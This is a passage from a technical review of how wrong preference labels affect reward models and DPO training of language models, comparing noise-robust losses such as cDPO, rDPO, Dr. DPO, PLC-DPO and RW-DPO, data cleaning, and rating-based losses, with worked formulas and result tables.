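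The reward models' confidence changed more. As the flip rate rose, the predicted chance that the chosen response would win moved towards 50% for every dataset and model size. The Bradley-Terry loss should produce this effect, because with 30% flips even a perfect response wins only 70% of its comparisons in the data. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the average difference between predicted and actual win rates) fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% flips, so the models trained without flips had been overconfident.

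Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, found greater harm from wrong labels when they tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs. The peak score of their standard Bradley-Terry reward model declined steadily when they flipped 10% and then 20% of the training labels, and it fell to chance when they flipped 50%. They compared this model with PaTaRM, a language model that assesses each response in writing against a set of criteria and then scores it. Training rewards an assessment of the chosen response if its score is above the rejected response's average, and an assessment of the rejected response if its score is below the chosen response's average. PaTaRM's peak score was higher with 10–20% of the labels flipped than with none flipped.

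Jian and colleagues suggest that mild noise kept PaTaRM from relying on superficial shortcuts. That is possible, but they compared each model's best score from any point in training, and a brief high can come from luck. At a flip rate of 50%, PaTaRM's score dropped and then recovered. Random labels can't have taught it anything, so the recovery must draw on abilities it had before that stage. The underlying language model, Qwen3-8B, already scored 78.1 on RewardBench without any reward training. But an existing ability to judge isn't enough by itself, because another model that wrote out its judgements, but compared the two responses directly, still collapsed at 50%.

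### A third of the labels wrong, and the same growth with data

Accuracy is only an indirect measure of how useful a reward model is to developers. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured usefulness directly, by testing how good a response each reward model could select. The researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true preference and used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, all written by the same language model for 1,000 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on these labels. They then used each small model to select the best of up to 8,192 responses to a new prompt, and scored the selected response with the large model.

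With M labelled pairs, the best achievable gain grew in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant. Going from 600 to 300,000 pairs multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The researchers then replaced the labels with random draws from the Bradley-Terry model for reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The same law still described the growth, though slightly less well. It explained 95.1% of the variation for the smaller model, down from 99.2%, and 96.3% for the larger model, down from 98.9%.

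The Bradley-Terry model would produce a flip rate of a third if every pair had a gap of about 0.7. Most of the reversed labels were therefore probably on close calls, where choosing the wrong response does little harm. The result also concerns the shape of the curve more than its height. A reward model that gained much less from every dataset could follow the same law equally well, so the good fit doesn't mean that the noise did little harm. Aouad and colleagues expect that when labels are noisy, it takes more data for the predicted growth to appear clearly.

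### Right order, wrong distances

In Luo and colleagues' results table, the win rate nearly doubles from top to bottom, while preference accuracy stays between 64.7% and 66.7%. After one pass, accuracy was slightly higher with flipped labels than without. They state that accuracy does not track the quality of the generated answers in their experiment. They found much the same discrepancy within a single set of models as there is between the DPO and reward-model studies.

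Accuracy requires only that the better response gets the higher score. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their order, so a model that learned the smaller gaps perfectly would be as accurate as one that learned the original gaps.

Training a language model also depends on the size of the gap. With β at 0.5, ideal training on a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse one by 55. With 30% flips, the gap estimated from the labels shrinks to 0.63, and training multiplies the odds by only 3.5. The trained model ranks the two responses correctly but still often gives the worse one. A developer could partly compensate by choosing a smaller β, though this would work less well for large gaps, which shrink by a greater proportion.

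This may be one reason noise had so little effect on the scaling law. Picking the highest-scoring response depends only on the order of the scores. Aouad and colleagues also tried a form of optimization that uses the gaps between scores, but they varied its strength and reported the best result, so a uniformly smaller reward would not have hurt that result either.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes an experiment that more directly separates the order of two responses from the distance between them. Its training method uses ordinary preference labels and a second kind of label, which records which of two preference pairs has the clearer winner. Flipping half of the second kind, and none of the first, lowered the win rates of both versions of the method. In one version, accuracy on held-out pairs slightly increased, which the paper attributes to less overfitting.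 In that version, wrong information about distance made the language model worse without harming its ability to order two responses.

Accuracy can also look stable because the test labels contain errors. If 20% of them are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. Measured accuracy therefore falls by only six points when true accuracy falls by ten.

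### Differences in data, judge and model

Experimenters usually report only the flips they added. If labels are already wrong at a rate of ε₀, adding random flips at a rate of ε brings the total error rate to ε₀ + ε − 2ε₀ε. For example, if a fifth of UltraFeedback's labels were already wrong, adding 30% flips would make the total 38%, close to the range where Gao and colleagues found a steep decline. The baseline without added flips would also be weaker than one trained on correct labels, so the experiment would understate the harm from noise. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using their gold reward model both to define the correct labels and to score the results.

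The size of a win rate depends on the judge. Luo and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It gives each answer a precise score, so small but consistent differences can produce lopsided win rates. Cho and colleagues checked the same judge against a commercial language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 80 questions. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained with their own method against one trained with DPO. Their model's win rate was 76.9% with the reward model as judge and 61.3% with Claude. A drop to 34.5% might therefore be considerably smaller with another judge.

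The effect of model size is less clear. Shen and colleagues found that Llama2-7B lost more accuracy than the two smaller models on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, which fits the idea that a larger model can memorize flipped labels more easily. On the other two datasets, it did about as well as the smaller models. The chat version of Llama2-7B kept 92.7% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF, compared with 78.9% for the base version. Its developers had already trained the chat version on part of that dataset, so prior training may matter more than size.

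### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of these experiments flipped labels at random, but real annotators' errors follow patterns. *When Human Preferences Flip* tests DPO with flips that follow a rule. An artificial annotator calculates its chance of error on each pair from features such as the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths, and it mislabels every pair where that chance is above 80%. The experimenters adjusted the rule until it flipped the share of pairs they wanted. They then trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources.

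The table's "if copied" columns give the expected accuracy if the trained model reversed its preference on every test pair that the rule would have flipped, assuming the rule applies to the same share of the test pairs. The win rates are against the model before DPO, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Flip rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | If copied | Win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | If copied | Win rate |
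|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | – | 67.0% | 98.9% | – | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 57.3% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 26.9% |

Accuracy fell almost as much as it would have if the model had learned all of the annotator's mistakes. This agrees with the theory in the previous section, where a model that can distinguish the misjudged pairs from the others learns the wrong preference for them. Random flips follow no such rule that a model could learn. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about one point with 30% random flips, while the patterned flips on UltraFeedback lowered it by 13 points. The models differ, and so do the data, since the UltraFeedback flips were made in a subset of 42,400 pairs while the unflipped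 run used all 61,100. But neither difference is likely to explain why the decline is so close to what copying the annotator's errors would produce.

The win rates are harder to interpret. On HH_Golden, 10% patterned flips made the model worse than it had been before DPO, even though it still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly. The win rate of SimPO, a related loss that has no reference model, fell from 65% to 30% under the same conditions, so the drop is probably not an accident of one training run. The paper links this fragility to the distinct sources of the two responses, which make overfitting easier. The better response is also nearly always easy to recognize in this dataset, so a flipped label would strongly contradict the model's ranking and get close to full weight in training. Neither explanation fully accounts for why errors in a tenth of the pairs would worsen the answers to most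 prompts.

On UltraFeedback, the win rate dropped at first and then recovered to about 64%, while accuracy approached chance. Pythia-1B is a weak model, so many of UltraFeedback's rejected responses are probably better than what it would write itself. If so, training it towards either response in a pair could improve its answers. The rule for choosing which pairs to flip may also have differed between flip rates, because the experimenters fitted it separately for each one. One series of uneven results isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

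All of these errors are still artificial. To measure how much natural errors harm a model, researchers would have to train one model on a dataset's original labels and another on the same pairs with corrected labels. Argilla's comparison of Notus with Zephyr comes closest among the experiments described so far, and the two models scored almost the same. But Argilla's new labels followed a different standard, and win rates above 90% on one of the two benchmarks left little room for improvement.

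Experiments that flip labels at random could overestimate or underestimate the harm from natural labeling errors. Errors on pairs of similar quality probably do less harm than random flips, while biases shared among labelers may do more, because a model can learn them as a consistent pattern.

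## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers who have only binary labels can choose a training loss that limits the harm from wrong ones. Older corrections assume that every label in the dataset is equally likely to be flipped, while newer methods adjust each pair according to how strongly the model's prediction conflicts with the pair's label. In the most direct comparison, the newer methods did much better, but only a small part of their lead seems to come from finding the flipped labels.

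### One flip rate for every pair

The allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017 is a correction of this kind, with a flip rate of 5%. For any flip rate ε, the observed label has probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m), and the loss becomes

−log( ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(m) )

This random-answer loss never exceeds −log ε, however strongly the model contradicts the label.

Label smoothing trains on every pair in both directions but gives the labelled direction more weight. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO:

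(1 − ε) × (−log σ(m)) + ε × (−log σ(−m))

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO, or rDPO, uses

[ (1 − ε) × (−log σ(m)) − ε × (−log σ(−m)) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model favours the better response by 2. The DPO loss is 0.13 if the label is correct and 2.13 if it is flipped. The corresponding losses are 0.53 and 1.73 for cDPO, and −0.54 and 2.79 for rDPO. If 20% of labels are flipped, the rDPO loss averages 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which equals the DPO loss on a correct label. This is why Chowdhury and colleagues call the rDPO loss unbiased.

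The table shows how hard each loss pushes the model towards the response labelled chosen. A negative number means that it pulls back.

| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Correct label (m = 2) | Flipped label (m = −2) | Average push towards the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| Random-answer loss | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

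With cDPO, a single pair pushes its margin m up with strength σ(−m) − ε, which reaches zero at a margin of 1.4 when ε = 0.2. Above that, training lowers the margin, so the model can't become more than 80% confident in any label, including a flipped one it has memorized. But the formula doesn't distinguish flipped labels from correct ones. The limit is the same for every pair, and the strongest push still comes from the labels that the model contradicts most.

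Smoothing can make the problem worse because, on average, it has the same effect as flipping another share ε of the labels at random. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, smoothing at 0.2 raises the effective share of wrong labels to 32%, and the balance point for clear-cut pairs falls from 1.4 to 0.8.

rDPO's average gradient equals that of DPO on clean labels, but a flipped label moves the model in the wrong direction faster than it would under DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The correction relies on other pairs to outweigh this effect. At a flip rate of 0.2, the gradient weight on each pair never drops below a third, so the margin on a memorized pair grows without limit.

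They tested these losses on GPT-2 Large, which they trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews. DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. rDPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, smoothing did help, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the rDPO correction raised it to 0.94.

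### The random-answer loss returns

In July 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived a loss by working out how flips distort the best-fitting model and then inverting the distortion:

−log( (e^m + a) / (e^m + 1) ), where a = ε / (1 − ε)

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε turns this into the random-answer loss. The two differ only by a constant, so training with either gives the same result. Chowdhury and colleagues had correctly described this form as biased, because its average over flipped and correct labels doesn't equal the clean DPO loss. Wang and colleagues also correctly call it unbiased, but in a different sense, meaning that with the right flip rate, the loss is lowest at the true preference.

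The loss assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset, but the labels that the model contradicts most have little effect on training, a useful property that cDPO and rDPO lack. At a flip rate of 0.2, the loss's push peaks at a margin of −0.7 and then declines to 0.23 at −2 and 0.05 at −4.

Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but their proof assumes that the better response would always win without flips. For close calls, an overestimate preserves which response is better but not by how much. If the assumed flip rate is 0.4, for example, the loss treats every response that wins more than 60% of its comparisons as certain to win.

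They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization data, flipping 0, 20 or 40% of the labels. With GPT-5 as the judge, models trained with their loss won an average of 85.9% of comparisons with the starting model, against 84.7% for rDPO, 71.4% for DPO and 70.7% for cDPO. With a smaller Qwen model, the lead over rDPO was wider, at 79.4% against 74.5%.

### Discounting the pairs that the model contradicts

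DPO averages the logarithms of the label probabilities, so a few very improbable labels can dominate the loss. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, average the probabilities first and take the logarithm afterwards. At its default setting, their Dr. DPO loss is

−log( average of σ(m) over the pairs )

Each pair's weight in the update is then proportional to σ(m) × σ(−m), which is the same at margins of 2 and −2. When the correct label has a margin of 2 and the flipped label a margin of −2, DPO gives the flipped label about seven times as much weight, while Dr. DPO weights them equally. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the correct ones outweigh the wrong ones at any margin, so there is no balance point. Another parameter can make the discount steeper.

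Wu and colleagues' formula reweights the data to make the labels as probable as possible under the current model. This is the most favourable case, not the worst case they say it prepares for. Pairs that the model already ranks the same way as their labels gain weight.

In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained with Dr. DPO and with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. Dr. DPO won 61.7% of the comparisons and DPO won 49.0%. With no added flips, Dr. DPO won only 56.7%, although its preference accuracy was higher (66.2%, against 58.8% with the flips). Correcting wrong labels can't explain why Dr. DPO's win rate was higher when more labels were wrong.

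Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine a new loss with filtering in *ROPO*. The loss consists mainly of σ(−m), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) sum to 1, random flips rescale the average of this term without changing which order minimizes it. On its own, the term's best fit turns every preference above 50% into a certainty, but adding a small share of the ordinary DPO loss softens this. After each round of training, they drop the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. They then sample new responses to the prompts from those pairs and add pairs in which an original response beats a new one.

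When Liang and colleagues filtered summaries in this way, 60% of the dropped pairs had artificially flipped labels, compared with about 34% when they ranked the pairs by DPO loss. In their ablation on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it further to 88.1%, and the added responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The loss therefore improved the win rate more than filtering did, although they call filtering the most effective part of the method.

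Hölder-DPO (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) also reduces a pair's influence when the contradiction is large. According to Luo and colleagues, it can also locate wrong labels, but its guarantee covers the effect of outliers on the model, not which wrong labels it will find.

All these losses fail when annotators reverse most of the labels on one kind of pair, because the model learns the reversed preference and then contradicts the few correct labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* instead proposes FA-DPO, which uses logistic regression to estimate each pair's flip probability from measurable features. If it correctly assigned a flip probability of 70% to pairs with subtle false claims, training could reverse those labels. Luo and colleagues point out that the method is reliable only if its model of the flips is correct, which can't be verified from the labels alone.

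### Sorting pairs into correct, flipped and tied

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues released in August 2026, can reverse a doubtful label as well as discount it. It subtracts the recent average margin from each pair's margin and divides by the recent spread. A high value counts as evidence that the label is correct, a low value as evidence of a flip, and a value near zero as weak evidence of a tie. The method turns these scores into three shares, which weight the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the responses swapped, and a loss that shrinks the margin in either direction. The first 7% of training uses plain DPO because the margins are uninformative at that stage.

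Subtracting the average means that a pair can count as mild evidence of a flip even when the model agrees with its label. For example, this happens to a pair with a margin of 0.5 when the average margin and the spread are both 1.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO and several other losses with DPO on four datasets, without adding any flipped labels. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over DPO on the same data.

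| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 |

PLC-DPO was the most consistent. rDPO had the largest gain in the table, on HH-Golden, but this probably has little to do with wrong labels, because the better response in that dataset is nearly always obvious. rDPO pushes harder on every pair, which may have suited the data. On UltraFeedback, rDPO did worse than DPO, whereas Wang and colleagues found it clearly better (72.1% against 65.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). Wang and colleagues tuned each method's settings, while Cho and colleagues used one fixed setup, so the ranking of these losses depends partly on tuning.

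Cho and colleagues also replaced some UltraFeedback pairs with ties, whose two responses had equal ratings. Methods that classify every label as either "correct" or "flipped" have no suitable category for these pairs. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% when ties made up 30% of the data.

### RW-DPO step by step

Luo and colleagues published RW-DPO in October 2026. It takes the random-answer loss and replaces the single flip rate with a reliability weight w for each pair:

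P(observed label) = w × σ(m) + (1 − w) × σ(−m)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. Without some restraint, training could explain away every contradicted label by setting its weight to zero. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty that is zero at w = 1, grows as w falls, and eventually levels off, which keeps the cost of a full reversal finite. For a language model, training proceeds as follows:

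1. Train with plain DPO for the first 7% of the updates.
2. Divide each pair's margin by the typical spread of the last 2,000 margins. The average stays in, so a negative value always means that the model contradicts the label.
3. Keep w at 1 if the result is above −0.85.
4. Otherwise, lower w according to the strength of the contradiction and the penalty, and repeat the calculation until w settles.
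5. Update the model with these weights, and recompute a pair's weight when it comes up again in the next pass.

Suppose the spread is 1 and a pair has a margin of −2. Its weight falls to 0.66 on the first calculation and settles at 0.64. This modest reduction cuts the pair's push from 0.88 under DPO to 0.07. At the settings Luo and colleagues used for the language model, w can't fall below 0.54, so in these runs RW-DPO reduces the influence of doubtful labels but never reverses them.

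Their theory also applies to deliberate flips, because it lets the wrong labels depend on the content of the pairs in any way. If the true margins are large enough and the initial DPO fit points in roughly the right direction, then as the dataset grows, the method recovers the true preference direction and finds the flips on clear-cut pairs. But a well-chosen minority of flips can point the initial fit in the wrong direction, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also assumes a simple linear model and settings that allow reversal, so it doesn't cover the language-model experiments.

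In simulations of the linear model with random flips, RW-DPO had an average relative error of 0.381, compared with 0.632 for DPO. The statistician John Copas's 1988 version of the random-answer loss came very close, at 0.385, and found the preference direction slightly more accurately than RW-DPO. RW-DPO had a clearer advantage on clean labels, where its error was 0.178, compared with 0.311 for the random-answer loss. Luo and colleagues didn't include the random-answer loss in their language-model comparison, so it is unclear how much a separate weight for each pair adds there.

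### Better than training on the original labels

That comparison used the small Qwen model and UltraFeedback pairs described in the previous section. Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. All win rates below are against DPO trained for two passes on the original labels.

| Method | One pass, average over 10–30% flips | Two passes, average over 10–30% flips | Two passes, no added flips |
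|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 29.3 | 36.8 | – |
| DPO | 30.0 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| rDPO | 30.4 | 45.3 | – |
| PLC-DPO | 39.2 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| RW-DPO | 39.3 | 54.1 | 52.8 |

After one pass, cDPO, DPO and rDPO were nearly equal. When all margins are close to zero, the three losses push every pair in the same direction, and the strength of the push differs only by a constant factor, which the optimizer largely cancels out. The results separated in the second pass, when margins had probably grown enough for the formulas to have different effects. The order then matched the calculation for a single pair, with cDPO below DPO and rDPO above it.

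PLC-DPO and RW-DPO resisted label flips only after the second training pass. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate was 48.8% with no added flips and 31.6% with 30% added flips. After two passes, its win rate with 30% added flips was 55.1%, slightly higher than with none, though results at that flip rate varied by about three points between seeds.

It is odd that either method beat DPO trained on the original labels, because a method that found every added flip and did nothing else would only match that baseline, at 50%. RW-DPO found only 30–31% of the flips and also reduced the weight of 11–13% of the correctly labelled pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, about 2,750 of the 3,970 wrong labels kept full weight. They made up 16% of the pairs left at full weight, compared with 20% of all pairs.

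Judging from DPO's results at 10% and 20% flips, a reduction of that size would add one or two points, but RW-DPO scored twelve points higher than DPO. The flips it found probably had a disproportionate effect, because strongly contradicted labels have the most influence in DPO. That still can't explain why RW-DPO did better than training without any added flips.

PLC-DPO's gains are even harder to attribute to label correction. Luo and colleagues calculated that flipped and unflipped pairs received almost exactly the same amount of correction. Cho and colleagues had found better detection in one of their tests, where a flipped pair had a 73% chance of receiving a higher flip score than an unflipped one. In another test, which placed the flips on hard pairs, that chance was only 29% at a flip rate of 5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when Cho and colleagues removed the reversed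 loss from PLC-DPO, its average win rate on the original UltraFeedback labels dropped from 59.0% to 51.6%.

This may be because many of the original labels were already wrong by the judge's standard. The same reward model served as the judge in both papers, and Cho and colleagues found that it disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels on 8,000 held-out pairs. PLC-DPO's flip score predicted these disagreements fairly well. A method that departs from the labels where the judge does will score well even if the judge is wrong.

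Preference accuracy fits this explanation. With 30% of labels flipped, it was 61.2% for RW-DPO and 65.3% for DPO, so RW-DPO agreed with the dataset's labels less often, even though its answers did better with the judge. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO also shrank when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the reward model as judge.

Both methods may also regularize training more generally. They reduce the influence of the pairs that the model fits worst, which could limit memorization even when the labels are correct. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the same amount of correction to randomly chosen pairs. If the win rate stayed the same, the gain would not come from identifying wrong labels.

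### When a surprising label is correct

Except for FA-DPO, all the methods that adjust each pair treat the model's disagreement with a label as evidence that the label is wrong. They therefore cannot distinguish a flipped label from a correct one that contradicts what the model has learned.

Every margin starts at zero, which limits the influence of the model's preferences from before preference training. After the first stage of plain DPO, a pair's margin mainly reflects what the model has learned from the other pairs. The correct labels most likely to be discounted are therefore those that go against the pattern in the rest of the data. If nine labels in ten favour the longer response, correct labels that favour a short one will tend to have low margins, and the method will discount examples from which the model could have learned when to be brief.

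Luo and colleagues note that their loss stays the same if every label and every weight is reversed, so it can't be used to distinguish a mostly correct dataset from a mostly wrong one. Starting from a DPO fit makes the method treat the majority of labels as correct. In simulations where label flips depended on an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO reduced the average error in direction only from 34 to 32 degrees. When 40% of the labels were flipped, every method they tried was off by at least 58 degrees.

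When 10% of the labels were flipped, only 24% of those RW-DPO marked as doubtful were wrong, so it reduced the weight of about three correct labels for every flipped one it found. The win rates suggest that this did little harm on average, but an average over 2,000 general prompts could hide the loss of a rare skill.

ROPO's results on other datasets show that this kind of error can make a model considerably worse. Cho and colleagues used ROPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on Nectar. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained without added flips won only 26% of its comparisons with DPO, while the one trained with 30% flips won 69%. Dropping a fifth of the pairs evidently works much better on noisy data than on clean data, although another implementation might have done better.

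Cho and colleagues tested whether early mistakes reinforce themselves by extending the stage of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training, on data with 20% flips. Detection hardly changed, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. This is good evidence against a runaway effect from the first few updates. It is weaker evidence about a bias that most of the labels share, since a longer stage of plain DPO would teach the model that bias more thoroughly. They acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the trained model and its reference have the same systematic errors. A more direct test would add a few correct labels that contradict the general pattern, such as expert corrections of a common misconception, and measure whether the model still learns from them.

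### Cleaning the data first

Developers can also look for wrong labels first and then train with an ordinary loss. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 methods for cleaning preference data across datasets, models and training algorithms. Cleaning beforehand can use evidence from outside the model being trained, such as a second annotator or an existing reward model. People can also inspect the suspicious pairs, as Argilla did with UltraFeedback. But a robust loss needs no extra annotator or model, and it can treat a pair differently as training progresses.

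Once a method has marked some labels as doubtful, the developer must either remove those pairs or reverse their labels. RW-DPO's detection rates show how much this choice matters. The table is based on the assumption that the original labels were correct.

| Flip rate before cleaning | After removing the marked pairs | After reversing the marked labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 20% | 16% | 23% |
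| 30% | 26% | 30% |

Reversing a label helps only if the label is more likely to be wrong than right. At most half of the labels that RW-DPO marked were wrong, so reversing them all would not have improved the data, and in most cases would have made it worse. Removing the marked pairs lowers the flip rate at this level of accuracy, but it also discards up to three correct pairs for each wrong one. These correct pairs are the surprising ones, so removal has the same weakness as a robust loss.

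Reversal works much better when the errors fall only on clear-cut pairs. Luo and colleagues simulated such errors and, using stricter settings, reversed between 27% and 85% of the wrong labels, depending on how clear-cut the pairs were. At least 98% of the labels they reversed had been wrong.

Using an outside reward model avoids relying on the model being trained, but it introduces a different standard for judging responses. Cleaning UltraFeedback with the reward model that judged these experiments would have flagged more than a fifth of the labels before any flips were added. Some of those labels are presumably wrong, and others reflect a different view of what makes a response good.

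## How ratings enter the training loss

The losses in the previous section use the model's own margin to assess a doubtful label. Ratings add evidence from outside the model and show how far apart the two responses are. Of the several training methods that use ratings, most limit the harm from a small rating error. In some, the label has no effect, so a flipped label does no damage if the ratings are right. The experiments provide less evidence about this than the formulas do, because they mostly used datasets whose labels came from the ratings.

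### A target instead of a direction

Suppose one response is truly 0.5 points better than another, but noise in the ratings makes the measured gap −0.3. A dataset that takes its labels from the ratings will mark the worse response as chosen. The logistic loss uses only that label, so it pushes the model towards the worse response, with a weight that starts at 0.5 and never reaches zero.

A loss that uses the size of the gap can be as simple as

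(m − g)²

where g is the rating gap. The loss is lowest when the margin equals the gap, so training stops once the worse response leads by 0.3. That is still the wrong order, but the margin misses its proper value by only 0.8. How much this changes the model's answers depends on β. With β at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the worse response against the better one by 1.8. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 20.

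If rating errors average zero over many similar pairs, the squared loss brings the margin to the true gap of 0.5, however noisy the ratings are. The logistic loss brings it to ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped by noise. If the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.8, noise flips 27% of the labels and the margin settles at 1.0. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, noise flips 0.6% and the margin settles at 5.1. More accurate ratings therefore make the logistic loss exaggerate a small difference more.

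The size of the gap also helps find the right order. With the noisier ratings, the average of nine measured gaps gives the wrong order 3% of the time, compared with 6% for a majority vote of nine labels taken from the same ratings.

Using the size of the rating gap reduces the harm from small rating errors but can increase the harm from large ones. Suppose one of the poor UltraFeedback responses that wrongly received a 10 deserves a 1, and its competitor has a 6. The recorded gap is 4 in favour of the worse response. At a margin of zero, the squared loss has a gradient with respect to the margin that is four times as large for this pair as for a correctly rated pair with a gap of 1. With DPO, the two gradients would be the same size.

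### Matching the rating gap

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) proposed this squared loss for language models. A reward model scores both responses before training, and g is the difference between its scores. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both g and m, so the loss stays the same. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the label, and the method can use unlabelled pairs.

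If the data covered every possible pair of responses, the model with the lowest loss would provably also strike the best balance between reward and drift from the reference model. The proof assumes finite scores but doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. IPO is the special case in which every chosen response outscores the rejected one by the same amount.

In their experiments, however, the reward model learns from the same preference labels, so flipped labels can still harm training through its scores. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a true gap of 2 between two responses' scores looks like a gap of about 1, and distillation passes this smaller gap on to the language model. Using a separate reward model still helps because one flipped label rarely decides the scores of its own pair.

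Because a single reward model can be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also tried a cautious version that uses several. It looks for a language model that improves on the reference model even when scored by the least favourable reward model. In practice, this adds a penalty when the trained model gives too little probability to responses that are likely under the reference model.

They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model first relabelled all the pairs, and the researchers then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the cautious version, they trained five reward models on subsets with different shares of wins for the longer summary. Distillation, especially the cautious version, did about as well as DPO and IPO on data without a length bias and significantly better on biased data. Because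 the oracle chose the winner of every pair, no label was wrong by its standard. The test therefore covers biased selection of pairs, which can mislead a model even when every label is correct.

Nvidia's loss for its 340-billion-parameter model compares win probabilities instead of gaps. The ratings imply that the chosen response wins with probability σ(ηg), where η sets the scale of the ratings, and the model implies a probability of σ(m). The loss in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* measures the distance between the two:

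σ(ηg) × log( σ(ηg) / σ(m) ) + σ(−ηg) × log( σ(−ηg) / σ(−m) )

Its push on the margin is σ(ηg) − σ(m), which is zero when m = ηg and never exceeds 1. In the example with the wrong rating of 10, the faulty pair's push is now only twice that of the pair with a gap of 1. Swapping the responses leaves this loss unchanged too. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) generalizes the loss into a framework in which DPO and many other losses correspond to different choices of distance and target reward.

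Nvidia trained the model with DPO and then ran three rounds with this loss, each starting from the previous round's model. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model followed every precise instruction.

| Stage | MT-Bench | School mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Precise instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.99 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| After DPO | 7.90 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
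| After one round with ratings | 8.21 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| After three rounds with ratings | 8.22 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

The gains are large, but more than the loss changed. The DPO stage used 160,000 pairs, while the later stage used 300,000 and filtered the chosen responses less strictly. The model also trained for longer. To isolate the effect of the ratings, Nvidia would have needed to run further rounds of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs.

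Some of Nvidia's pairs have labels that are independent of the ratings. For mathematics problems with known answers, Nvidia made the correct solution the chosen response, regardless of its reward model score. But the loss ignores which response is labelled as chosen, so these labels can't correct wrong ratings. If the reward model scores the wrong solution higher, g is negative and the loss pushes the model towards the wrong solution.

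### Soft labels

A dataset can record the annotators' confidence as a soft label instead of recording a rating gap. If seven out of ten people prefer response A, its soft label is 0.7. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) obtains soft labels from an AI judge. The judge compares two responses in both orders, and the soft label s is the average probability it gives to the preferred one. The value of s always lies between 0.5 and 1.

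cDPO can use soft labels if each pair has its own ε, equal to 1 − s. The push on the margin is then s − σ(m), which reaches zero when the model is as confident as the judge. Nvidia's loss gives the same push if s is the win probability that the ratings imply.

The paper proposes another loss, GDPO:

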